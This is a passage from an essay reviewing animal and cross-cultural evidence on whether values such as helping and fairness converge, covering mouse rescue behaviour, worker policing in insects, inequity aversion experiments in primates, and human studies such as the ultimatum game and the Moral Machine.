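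The teams' findings differ on the effect of familiarity. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found more biting and tongue-pulling between familiar mice. Cao and colleagues found that males treated strangers and cage mates alike, while females pulled strangers' tongues less. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice*, found the same pattern in licking, with males licking both alike and females licking strangers less. Yet some researchers on Sun and Zhang's team suggested to Scientific American that females might have more empathy than males, because females sometimes did tend strangers. The findings also differ on dead companions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' mice tried to revive them, but the mice in the other two experiments mostly did not.

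James Burkett, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, argues in Lambert (2025), *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates*, that the preference for familiar mice shows the behaviour is more than a reflex. Kin selection and reciprocity also predict this preference, since a wild mouse's familiar companions are likely to be its relatives or long-term neighbours.

Several experiments link the reviving behaviour to oxytocin, a chemical messenger involved in bonding and parental care. Sun, Zhang and colleagues showed that the behaviour requires it. Zhang and colleagues found that oxytocin acts by two routes. One leads to the central amygdala, a region that handles emotion. Mice without oxytocin receptors there were slower to approach an unconscious companion, licked it less and had lower levels of a stress hormone. The other route controls the licking itself. When the researchers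 artificially stimulated the cells at the end of this route, mice that were alone licked the chamber wall. Sun, Wu and Hong (2025), in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, found that another part of the amygdala responds differently to an unresponsive companion than to one that is awake but stressed, and that it drives grooming of the companion's head.

These results show that mice detect a companion's condition and respond to it, but there is less agreement about what they are trying to do. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago, thinks they are investigating something strange. She compares the unconscious mouse to someone who finds a dropped $20 note and benefits, even though the person who dropped it was not helping. Sun, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that curiosity should fade, so they repeated the experiment over five days. The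 behaviour increased slightly. According to Lambert, Mason replied that mice might need longer to get used to an unconscious companion. That is possible, but without some estimate of how long, no experiment could count against the curiosity explanation.

Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, raises the more specific objection that posture might explain the results of the same experiment. The researchers laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, a rare position for a mouse, and the "sleeping" mice on their bellies. The other mice tended the unconscious and dead mice but mostly ignored the "sleeping" ones. An exposed, open mouth might be enough to trigger ordinary grooming, which would clear the airway only incidentally. Testing unconscious mice on their bellies would help settle this. Arakawa adds that mice also eat one another under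 some conditions, so anyone who takes the tongue-pulling as evidence of an intention to rescue should be ready to take the cannibalism as evidence of an intention to murder.

Zhang and colleagues' own results fit a third explanation, that the helper is relieving its own stress. Mice separated from an unconscious companion by a divider had higher stress hormone levels than mice next to a conscious one. Licking the companion lowered the helper's stress, and a drug that blocks stress signals reduced the licking. But the drug also made the mice worse at telling an unconscious mouse from a conscious one, so some may have helped less because they didn't notice the problem. In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) mention both stress relief and preparation for a threat as possible explanations for rodent helping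 in general.

It is hard to tell whether an animal helps to relieve its own distress or because it cares about its companion, since being upset by a companion's trouble is part of caring about it. One test would be to give a helping mouse an easy exit. A mouse that wanted only to feel better could leave, while one that wanted its companion to recover would have some reason to stay. Charron and colleagues describe an experiment that measured something similar in rats by varying the food they got from two levers, one of which also gave another rat an electric shock. The rats avoided the harmful lever when the harmless one gave as much food or nearly as much, but they avoided it less when it gave three pellets and the harmless one gave one. The rats gave up some food to spare another rat, which is some evidence of a final value, but they would not give up much.

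Experiments on mice suggest that helping other adults draws on some of the same brain circuits as parental care. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that the mice that spent the most time caring for pups also spent the most time comforting stressed adults. When the researchers silenced the cells that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted adults less. Both activities released dopamine in the brain's reward centre, so comforting a companion seems to be rewarding even without food. These results don't add another independent origin of helping, because mice may have inherited the relevant circuits from an ancestor they share with other mammals, including us.

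If adult helping evolved from parental care, its separate origins resemble those of the camera eye, which evolved in different lineages from some of the same inherited parts. The four or five cases would then be good evidence about animals that look after their young, but weaker evidence about minds that never had young to look after.

### When destroying eggs pays

Social insects offer a test of how conditions shape behaviour, because the theory predicts when a worker should help and when she should destroy other workers' eggs. In bees, wasps and ants, males develop from unfertilised eggs and have no father. Workers are females that usually cannot mate, but in many species they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become sons. Each worker would do best, genetically, by raising her own sons, to whom she is related by 0.5. The conflict is over whether she should tolerate other workers' sons.

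It helps to start with how closely the workers are related to one another. A father has only one set of genes and passes on all of it, so workers with the same father are related by 0.75. Workers with different fathers are related by 0.25. If the queen has mated with k males and uses their sperm equally, a worker shares a father with a fraction 1/k of the other workers. Her average relatedness to them is therefore

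0.75/k + 0.25(1 − 1/k) = 0.25 + 0.5/k

A worker passes on half her genes to a son, so workers are half as related to their sisters' sons as to their sisters. Their relatedness to their sisters' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/k, where k is the number of males the queen has mated with. Their relatedness to the queen's sons, who are their brothers, is 0.25 whatever the value of k.

| Queen's mates (k) | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons |
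|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen mates with one male, a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons, and selection favours leaving other workers' eggs alone. If the queen mates with two males, the worker is equally related to both. If the queen mates with more than two, selection favours destroying other workers' eggs so that the colony raises the queen's sons instead, which biologists call worker policing. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

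Workers of the European hornet police one another's eggs too, although their queens usually mate with only one male. A colony gets less work done when all its workers lay eggs, which can favour policing even where relatedness alone would not.

Darwin imagined people raised like hive-bees who had a duty to kill their brothers. Real worker bees have something like a duty too, but it varies with how many times their mother mated, so that a good worker would tolerate her sisters' eggs in some colonies and eat them in others. "Duty" is figurative here, since there is no evidence that bees disapprove of anything. But if intelligent species developed norms based on such instincts, the same evolutionary process could give two closely related species contradictory norms.

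### Animals that kill, and animals that live alone

Most experiments on animal values test for kindness, so it is easy to overlook killing. *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* lists infanticide, nurturing and indifference as the usual rodent responses to the young, and notes that males that have never mated often attack infants. Male lions that take over a group often kill its cubs, after which the mothers are soon ready to mate again.

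Selection can favour killing a sibling for the same reason it can favour feeding one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chicks who share their food each have a 30% chance of surviving, and that one chick alone has an 80% chance. A chick that kills its sibling gains 50 percentage points, and the sibling loses 30. With a relatedness of 0.5, the sibling's loss counts as 15 points, so selection favours the killing. Nazca boobies, a kind of seabird, often lay two eggs. If both hatch, the older chick pushes the younger out of the nest, and the younger dies.

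Chimpanzees sometimes cooperate to kill other chimpanzees. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (Brocard, Berton and colleagues, 2025) lists joint attacks and the defence of territory among the ways that wild chimpanzees help one another. Parties of males sometimes enter a neighbouring group's territory together and kill a chimpanzee they find alone. An observer who recorded only how the males treated one another on the way would find a lot of prosocial behaviour and miss the killing.

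In meerkats and marmosets, which both breed cooperatively, a dominant female sometimes kills a subordinate female's infants, leaving more helpers free to raise her own. Cooperative breeding is the best predictor of generosity in the group service test, but it also gives some females a motive for infanticide. These cases count against any claim that social life reliably leads animals to value the welfare of others of their kind, though they fit the narrower claim that it leads animals to value the welfare of some of them.

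Octopuses help separate the effects of social life from those of intelligence. They solve mazes, learn to open jars and, in one species, carry coconut shells to hide in later. They also live mostly alone, and many eat smaller octopuses. Nobody has found them helping other adults as magpies or marmosets do. Researchers have hardly looked, and a test designed for birds in a flock would be unfair to an animal that avoids company. Still, on present evidence, intelligence can evolve without this kind of helping. Octopus mothers do guard their eggs, usually without eating, and die at about the time the eggs hatch. This sacrifice benefits only their own offspring, as Hamilton's rule would suggest.

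Similar helping therefore seems to evolve repeatedly where similar conditions make it advantageous, and most of it goes to relatives, mates and familiar companions. This is only weak evidence for convergence, because people who think that values depend on history would also have expected most of these cases. Shared conditions are part of history, and helping one's own group is useful to animals with very different aims. The evidence would be much stronger if several unrelated lineages kept helping strangers at a real loss to themselves, with no prospect of return. Among these experiments, the parrots that favoured unrelated birds come closest, but they were feeding birds they lived with and gave up almost nothing to do it.

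## Whether animals object to unfairness

To object to unfairness, an animal must compare what it receives with what a partner receives, whereas it can help a companion without comparing itself to anyone. Inequity aversion is a negative response to that difference, whether the animal receives less or more than its partner. Refusing food doesn't by itself show that an animal made the comparison. Researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to find out by changing one feature of the situation at a time, and they still disagree.

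### The capuchin experiment

The dispute began with *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2003), which reported an experiment on capuchins, South American monkeys that readily share food. Two monkeys sat side by side, separated by mesh. The experimenter gave one a small stone as a token and held out her palm. If the monkey put the stone in her hand within 60 seconds, she gave it a piece of food. Then she did the same with the other monkey, and the monkeys alternated until each had had 25 turns.

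One capuchin, the subject, could earn only cucumber. Its partner earned cucumber in one condition and a grape in another. The capuchins chose grapes over cucumber at least 90% of the time. In a third condition, the partner got the grape without doing anything, and in a fourth, there was no partner and the experimenter put the grape in the empty cage. Only five monkeys completed all four conditions, all of them female because males had not reacted to unequal rewards in earlier tests. The results (Emory University, 2003) were as follows.

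| What happened to the other reward | Exchanges the subject completed |
|---|---|
| Partner earned cucumber | 95% |
| Partner earned a grape | 60% |
| Partner got a grape for nothing | 20% |
| Grape went into an empty cage | 55% |

In some of the failures, the monkey refused to return the stone, which these monkeys had rarely done in two years of trading. In slightly more than half, it returned the stone but then refused the cucumber it had earned, sometimes throwing it out of the cage.

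Brosnan and de Waal understandably interpreted the refusals as an early sense of fairness. The subject's own reward never changed, and it accepted cucumber when its partner got cucumber too. A monkey that cared only about how much food it got should have kept accepting it. Refusals also became more frequent when the partner did no work, as if the subjects were comparing effort as well as reward.

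Fletcher (2008) recounts an objection by the psychologist Clive Wynne, who noticed that the monkeys refused about as often when the grape went into an empty cage as when a partner earned it. A grape in an empty cage is not unfair to anyone, and whatever caused those refusals could also have caused the refusals when a partner got the grape.

Brosnan and de Waal replied in 2004 that refusals increased from turn to turn when a partner was getting grapes but decreased when the grapes were merely visible. Their statistics imply that they treated the turns as separate cases, although they all came from the same five monkeys. The best evidence that the monkeys compared their own treatment with a partner's is that they refused significantly more often when the partner got grapes for nothing than when they sat beside an empty cage. This isn't conclusive, because a neighbour eating grapes may simply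 make grapes harder to ignore.

Schweinfurth and Call point out in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity* that refusing also doesn't make the outcome fairer, since a monkey that rejects its cucumber ends up even further behind a partner that still has its grape. Brosnan and de Waal accepted that the monkeys could not change the division, and said they were looking for an evolutionary precursor of the human response. Adult humans also turn down the poorer reward in this kind of experiment, so the fact that refusing doesn't reduce the inequity does not rule out inequity aversion.

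### Disappointment with the food or with the person

Two rival explanations don't require the monkeys to compare what each of them gets. One is food disappointment, in which seeing a grape makes the animal expect one or makes cucumber less appealing. Researchers can test this by putting the better food in an empty cage, or by showing it to both animals and then giving both the poorer food. If refusals are just as common in these conditions as when a partner gets the better food, we don't need to suppose that the subject minds what its partner gets.

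In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed the other explanation, that an animal refusing food is protesting at the human, who could have given it something better and chose not to. If they are right, animals should refuse less when a machine hands out the food, because a machine makes no such choice.

In one study, each of nine chimpanzees took a tool out of an apparatus, saw which piece of food it would get, and could obtain the food by putting the tool back. It was always offered the poorer piece, while the better piece went to the neighbouring room, whether or not a partner was there. For some of the chimpanzees a person moved the food, and for the others the apparatus appeared to move it by itself. The chimpanzees refused in 26.1% of trials with the person and 2.4% with the machine. A partner's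 presence did not make refusals more common. When the person handed out the food, the chimpanzees refused more often when they were alone, perhaps because seeing another chimpanzee eat makes food harder to pass up.

An animal might also refuse in order to get the person to do better next time. Engelmann and colleagues think this unlikely because the chimpanzees rarely begged or threw the tool, and mostly went and sat in a corner. A more serious weakness is that each chimpanzee experienced only the person or only the machine, so the large difference is between two groups of four or five animals, and a few unusually stubborn chimpanzees could account for much of it.

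Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023), in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*, found a similar pattern in 12 macaques. They then added a condition in which the partner got the same poor food as the subject. The better food was still on display, so a monkey disappointed in the person should have kept refusing, but the monkeys almost never refused. That fits inequity aversion better than disappointment. However, the person never reached for the better food, so the monkeys may not have expected any. Titchener and colleagues conclude that the refusals had more than one cause.

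The results for bonobos were different again. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo in two experiments. One repeated a token-exchange experiment from 2009, with both foods in view whether or not the rewards were equal. Across the old and new data, which covered nine bonobos and 2,027 trials, the odds of completing an exchange were 3.25 times as high when both animals got the same food. The effect also appeared in the new data alone, although the bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials. But this experiment had no condition in which the better food went to nobody, so it could not rule out that the bonobos were just disappointed not to get the better food.

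The other experiment repeated the chimpanzee test with either a person or a machine giving out the food. This time, refusals were most common when a machine gave the better food to a partner. The table compares the results for the three species with what each explanation predicts.

| | Person, partner | Person, no partner | Machine, partner | Machine, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion predicts | More refusals | Fewer | More refusals | Fewer |
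| Food disappointment predicts | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Social disappointment predicts | More refusals | More refusals | Fewer | Fewer |
| Chimpanzees | Many | Most | Very few | Very few |
| Macaques (median per session) | 16.7% | 25% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bonobos | Fewer | Fewer | Most | Fewer |

The bonobos' refusals can't have been a protest at a person, because no person was there. But if they objected to inequality, they should also have refused more when a person gave a partner the better food, and they did not. This is stranger still because they did refuse more in the token experiment, where a person also handed out the food. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation, though they speculate that bonobos may be more accepting of what people decide to give them.

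I would not want an explanation to rest on this pattern yet.

Only three bonobos worked with the machine, and all six bonobos refused just 45 times in total. Because of a fault, the researchers had to repeat the condition with a machine and no partner after all three had finished their sessions with a partner. The faulty sessions had given similar results, which is reassuring, but three animals from one zoo group are still a very small sample.

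### Pooling the raw data

Small samples are a problem throughout this field, and one remedy is to combine them. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combines the original data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. In every study, an animal could accept or reject a reward while a partner received the same or better treatment.

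They coded each condition for both inequity and disappointment. A condition counted as inequity if a partner was present and got better food, or the same food for less work. It counted as disappointment if a person handled better food than the subject got, or a partner ate some. Showing both monkeys a grape and then giving both cucumber would count as disappointment but not inequity. Their statistical models allowed the effects to differ between species, studies and individual animals.

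The table gives the results for all species together, with the published coefficients converted into odds. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Prediction | Odds ratio for refusing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Animals refuse more when a partner gets better treatment | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Animals refuse more when better food appears | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Animals refuse more when a partner gets the better food than when it merely appears | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

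Only the appearance of better food had a statistically significant effect. The result was similar when Ritov and colleagues looked only at species that earlier studies had reported as inequity averse. They had planned the test of better treatment before collecting the data but added the other two tests later, so those two deserve a little more caution.

The most important comparison is between a partner getting the food and the food merely appearing, because it isolates the effect of the partner. The best estimate is no effect, but the interval extends to an increase of about 40% in the odds of refusing. The data for capuchins alone, from 30 monkeys, are much less informative. The estimate is a 39% increase, and the interval runs from a 14% decrease to a 129% increase. The pooled data are good evidence against a strong reaction to unfairness across cooperative animals in this kind of test,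 but they don't settle whether capuchins react strongly.

Ritov and colleagues' analysis also left out seven eligible data sets that they could not obtain, though only one of those had reported inequity aversion. They excluded every study of dogs, because these usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it stops. In *Inequity aversion in dogs*, McGetrick and Range (2018) argue that disappointment with the experimenter can't fully explain the results in dogs, because dogs worked longer without rewards when they were alone than when a partner was getting some.

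Experiments in which animals choose between divisions of food were also excluded, and their results have been more favorable to the fairness hypothesis. Schweinfurth and Call reviewed 17 studies of capuchins. Five of ten data sets from token exchanges showed evidence of inequity aversion, compared with four of five from tasks in which monkeys pulled a bar or drawer. In one of the pulling experiments, capuchins preferred giving a lower-ranking partner an equal share to giving it less, and the preference disappeared when a screen hid the partner. Disappointment does not easily explain this. However, a later experiment reproduced the preference only when both monkeys had helped to get the food, and the median study in the review had only eight monkeys.

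None of the five data sets in which capuchins got food without working showed inequity aversion. Defenders of the fairness hypothesis take this as evidence against the view that monkeys refuse food because they are disappointed not to get something better, since the better food was just as visible in these tests. A disappointed monkey might accept free cucumber but not bother to work for it. However, this wouldn't explain why the monkeys in the 2003 study so often rejected cucumber they had already earned.

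Researchers still disagree about whether animals object to unfairness. Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, maintains that individuals of some other species do respond negatively when a partner does better. She and her colleagues have since tested animals in groups, and in 2026 they reported that chimpanzees' responses to getting less depended on the quality of the food and on their relationships with the others present. *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости* (Петрова, September 2026) describes monkeys that accepted worse food than a companion got when this happened only occasionally.

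### The same test on people

A negative result is weak evidence against inequity aversion if the test would miss it even where it exists. In two experiments that Ritov and colleagues cite, children and adults did tasks equivalent to the animal ones. In both, a partner's better reward had an effect beyond disappointment, so the method can detect inequity aversion at least in humans.

In every society that researchers have studied, according to Ritov and colleagues, children as young as four will give up a reward rather than get less than someone else. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017), in *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities*, found that young children objected to getting either more or less than a partner. They did not object when there was no partner. Nine chimpanzees tried to get as much as they could, with or without a partner.

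Human and monkey refusals of unequal rewards aren't perfectly comparable. A person knows that another person designed the experiment, and may refuse a reward in protest. A monkey that disliked unfairness just as much might see no reason to refuse the cucumber.

### What each answer would mean for convergence

If only humans object to unfairness, then fairness has arisen once, and many animals cooperate without it. This counts against the idea that social life reliably produces fairness. Ritov and colleagues suggest that other animals may divide food by dominance instead, or may be unable to keep track of who got what and imagine a fairer division. If they lack the ability, someone who expects values to converge could say that fairness appears only in more intelligent minds. That may be true, but humans would be the only case supporting it.

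*Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (Primatology.net, 2026) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could pull away a tray that another was eating from. Agencia SINC's *Los chimpancés roban menos comida a sus amigos que al resto* adds that chimpanzees seem to expect special treatment from their closest companions. If so, they have something like a standard for how others should treat them, but it favours friends over equal shares. This would be a small real-life example of Darwin's point about the bees, that minds can share the form of morality without sharing its content.

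If bonobos object to unfairness and chimpanzees do not, it matters whether bonobos and humans inherited the trait from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Radovanović and colleagues think its absence in chimpanzees points to separate origins, but a shared origin is equally simple. Because bonobos and chimpanzees are each other's closest relatives, both explanations require two changes: either the ancestor of all three species acquired the trait and chimpanzees lost it, or humans and bonobos each acquired it separately. Several older experiments also reported inequity aversion in chimpanzees, and if those findings were right, a single inheritance would be the simplest explanation.

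Humans and bonobos would count as only one independent case if they inherited an aversion to unfairness from a common ancestor. If it evolved separately in each, there would be a second case, but not a very informative one, because the two species are so closely related.

Finding inequity aversion in several distantly related lineages, such as primates, dogs and crows, would support convergence most. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) argued that sensitivity to getting less than a partner is widespread in species that cooperate with animals other than relatives and mates. One experiment found it in crows and ravens, but tests of kea and four other parrot species did not. Even a clear pattern would be only moderate evidence, because reacting badly to getting less can help an animal avoid partners that exploit it.

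Two monkeys that each object to getting less than the other don't want the same outcome, since each would be happy to be the one that gets the grape. They would share a value in a stronger sense if each also objected to getting more, or to a third monkey being cheated. According to Brosnan, there is limited evidence that apes mind getting more, and the chimpanzees in Ulber and colleagues' study showed no sign of minding.

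## What human societies agree and disagree about

All humans inherited nearly the same brain from the same ancestors and depend on adults for years as children. If every society praised loyalty to one's family, that would fit the view that values depend on history, because human societies share most of their history. Universal human values are therefore weak evidence about what an alien or a machine would value.

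Disagreement between societies is more informative than agreement. If intelligence and social life were enough to give any mind the same values, humans should already share those values, because our minds are so similar. A value that humans still dispute is therefore unlikely to be shared by very different minds, unless long reflection would settle the dispute.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

The theory of morality-as-cooperation holds that moral rules solve the recurring problems of living and working together. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) took seven of these problems from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of the behaviour that solves each one: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors,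 dividing disputed goods and respecting property.

To test this, they searched a large archive of anthropologists' writings for passages about ethics and norms in 60 societies. These societies are a standard sample from six regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained anthropologist had lived in each one for more than a year and knew the language. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs. Curry and Mullins read them all and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the prediction, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

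Of 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one anthropologist, admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

"Universal" here means that no society in the sample condemned the behaviour overall. Curry and colleagues found only 4.4 of the seven values in the average society, and found the rule about dividing disputed goods, which is the closest to fairness, in only 15% of societies. Some values are probably missing because anthropologists didn't record them, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the values. The fairness figure is also low partly because the definition was strict. The third reader had counted sharing in general as fairness, but the other two counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute.

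Other coding rules made agreement easier to find. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Reciprocity covered both taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demanded vengeance and one that demanded mercy would have counted as agreeing. Nearly all the societies respected property, but they differed over who could own what, including whether people could own slaves.

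The theory also has a ready explanation for exceptions, which is that people condemn a cooperative act only when it conflicts with a more important form of cooperation. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thieves in roughly this way, as a case where boldness mattered more than respect for property. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom was unsure what finding would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for societies that reject, say, deference to superiors, and found none. That is a real result, but it is weaker than the figure of 961 out of 962 makes it seem.

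In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "cowardly" for a lack of heroism, and measured how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the 60 hand-coded societies to interpret the word counts.

| Value | Readers, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
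|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (word counts include generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The word counts are much less accurate than human readers. In the original 60 societies, they flagged 579 paragraphs as expressing family values, but human readers had put only 110 of those in that category. They also can't distinguish a text that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the method probably overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so the values should be about as common in the new societies as in the old ones. This is plausible, but it makes the result depend on the earlier hand coding. Both analyses also draw on the same archive, and *Gods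 are watching and so what?* warns that studies of this kind have systematic gaps in their data and unrepresentative samples.

The individual passages are more informative than the totals. One anthropologist reported that the Pashtun of northern Pakistan encourage children to steal and regard a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. Another reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one shared value outranks another. That explanation fits the Pashtun, who admire the thief's daring, better than it fits the !Kung. The anthropologist described the !Kung as seeing nothing to admire in a fighter, whereas the explanation requires that they admire him but care more about something else.

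### Calling something good and ranking it

Two societies can approve of all seven behaviours and still disagree about most hard cases, because hard cases usually involve a conflict between good things. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on Curry and colleagues' study, gives an example from ancient China. Confucius and Xunzi, a later Confucian, both valued family and disapproved of theft. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

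Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies ranked the seven values because they had recorded only whether each was present. But the rankings seemed to them to vary. Some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse, and some insisted on revenge where others cared more about keeping the peace. They noted 18 passages in which two of the values conflicted, nine of which involved family and group.

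The seven values also leave out much of morality. Bloom points out that people everywhere have strong moral views about sex and how to treat the dead, which are hard to see as rules about cooperation. Curry and colleagues expect to explain many of these views eventually. But a study that tests only rules about cooperation may find more agreement than one that covers all of morality.

### Dividing money with a stranger

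People can praise fairness without giving anything up, so researchers have also measured what they do when fairness costs them money. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money, in this case one or two days' wages, and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, each keeps their share, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Each pair played only once, and players usually did not know who their partner was. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

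No society behaved like this. But average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, whereas in industrial societies they are usually close to 44%. The table shows eight of the groups.

| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Sharing in everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation outside the family |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 | Hunters share meat, often reluctantly |
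| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | Families mostly work alone |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | Villagers pay jointly for schools and roads |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 | The whole camp shares each hunter's catch |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 58% | Researchers invented the low offers | Large crews hunt whales together |

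Henrich and colleagues suggest that players everywhere treated the game as an example of something familiar. The Au and Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in a subordinate position, with a debt that the giver can call in later. An Aché hunter leaves his catch at the edge of the camp, often saying that he caught nothing, and lets others find and divide it. Many Hadza hunters share only because they fear gossip and exclusion, and Hadza players made low offers and often refused them.

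Two features of a society predicted its average offer: how much people gained by working with others outside the family, and how much they relied on markets. Together these explained 68% of the variation between groups. A later analysis by the same team used a broader measure of market involvement and found 47%. Age, sex and wealth explained very little. The researchers ranked the societies by their own judgment, standing in a line and swapping places until the order seemed right, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The researchers also could not tell whether markets make people more generous to strangers or whether people who already treat strangers well find it easier to trade.

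An article in Evonomics argues that the game measures how people treat strangers when money is involved, and that low offers favour family and friends over people the player does not know. The results therefore do not show that the Machiguenga are less generous than the Lamalera. The societies may differ less in how much they value sharing than in whom they think they should share with. That would still be an important difference in values, because it affects how people treat strangers.

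### Intentions and excuses

People in Europe and North America usually judge an accidental injury less harshly than a deliberate one, and psychologists had widely assumed that people everywhere do the same. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people from eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and the rural European community of Storozhnitsa. Each person heard stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it. Listeners judged how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

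Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one step harsher were about five times as high when an act was intentional. The effect ranged from 20 times for theft to 1.5 times for the food taboo. Among the societies, it was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intent had no significant overall effect among the Himba, who are African herders, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

The Yasawans do take reasons into account in other cases. Like people in all the other societies, they excused someone who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit a person to get at a bucket and put out a fire. But unlike people in Los Angeles, they did not excuse someone who was insane or who made an honest mistake, such as breaking up a fight that was only a game. Yasawa belongs to a region where, in some contexts, it is improper to speculate about other people's reasons, which may explain part of the result.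 *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere sometimes judge by actions and outcomes alone. Speeding laws in Los Angeles, for example, apply to drivers who did not mean to speed.

The comparisons within each society are less secure than the overall pattern. A typical society had about 32 participants, and each person heard one of two versions of each wrong, so only about 16 heard any given version. The finding that intent made little or no difference to how the Hadza judged the poisoning therefore rests on two very small groups.

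One excuse, a sincere belief that the act was praiseworthy, did not soften judgments in any of the ten societies. In the story that tested it, a man hits a weak person to toughen him up and believes this is praiseworthy, although his community does not. People in all ten societies seem to hold others to standards that those others reject. This is agreement about the form of morality, and it makes disagreements about its content harder to live with.

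Another widely shared pattern is unattractive. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tend to condemn a wrong less when it happened far away or when an authority approved of it. If other minds converged on this pattern, they would also care less about what happens to distant strangers, including humans.

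### Countries that move apart

The Moral Machine is an online game about self-driving cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed and the player chooses which of two groups it will kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players around the world tended to spare more people rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old.

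The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which fell into three clusters that the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The names are only loosely geographical. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* puts Kenya and South Africa in the Western cluster, while Sophos' *Self driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice* (2018) puts France in the Southern one with Latin America. The players chose to play an online game, so they don't represent their countries well.

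A similar pattern appeared when 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The three sacrifices had the same order of acceptability in every country, but the percentage of people who found each one acceptable varied considerably. How much agreement we find between countries therefore depends on whether we compare the order or the percentages.

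Surveys taken at a single time can't show whether values are converging. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981, and Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people from 76 national cultures up to 2022. They found that countries' values had moved apart, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, although some scholars had expected countries to become more alike as they grew richer and more connected. The largest changes were on questions about tolerance and self-expression. Jackson and Medvedev list seven of these: whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and how important it is for children to be obedient.

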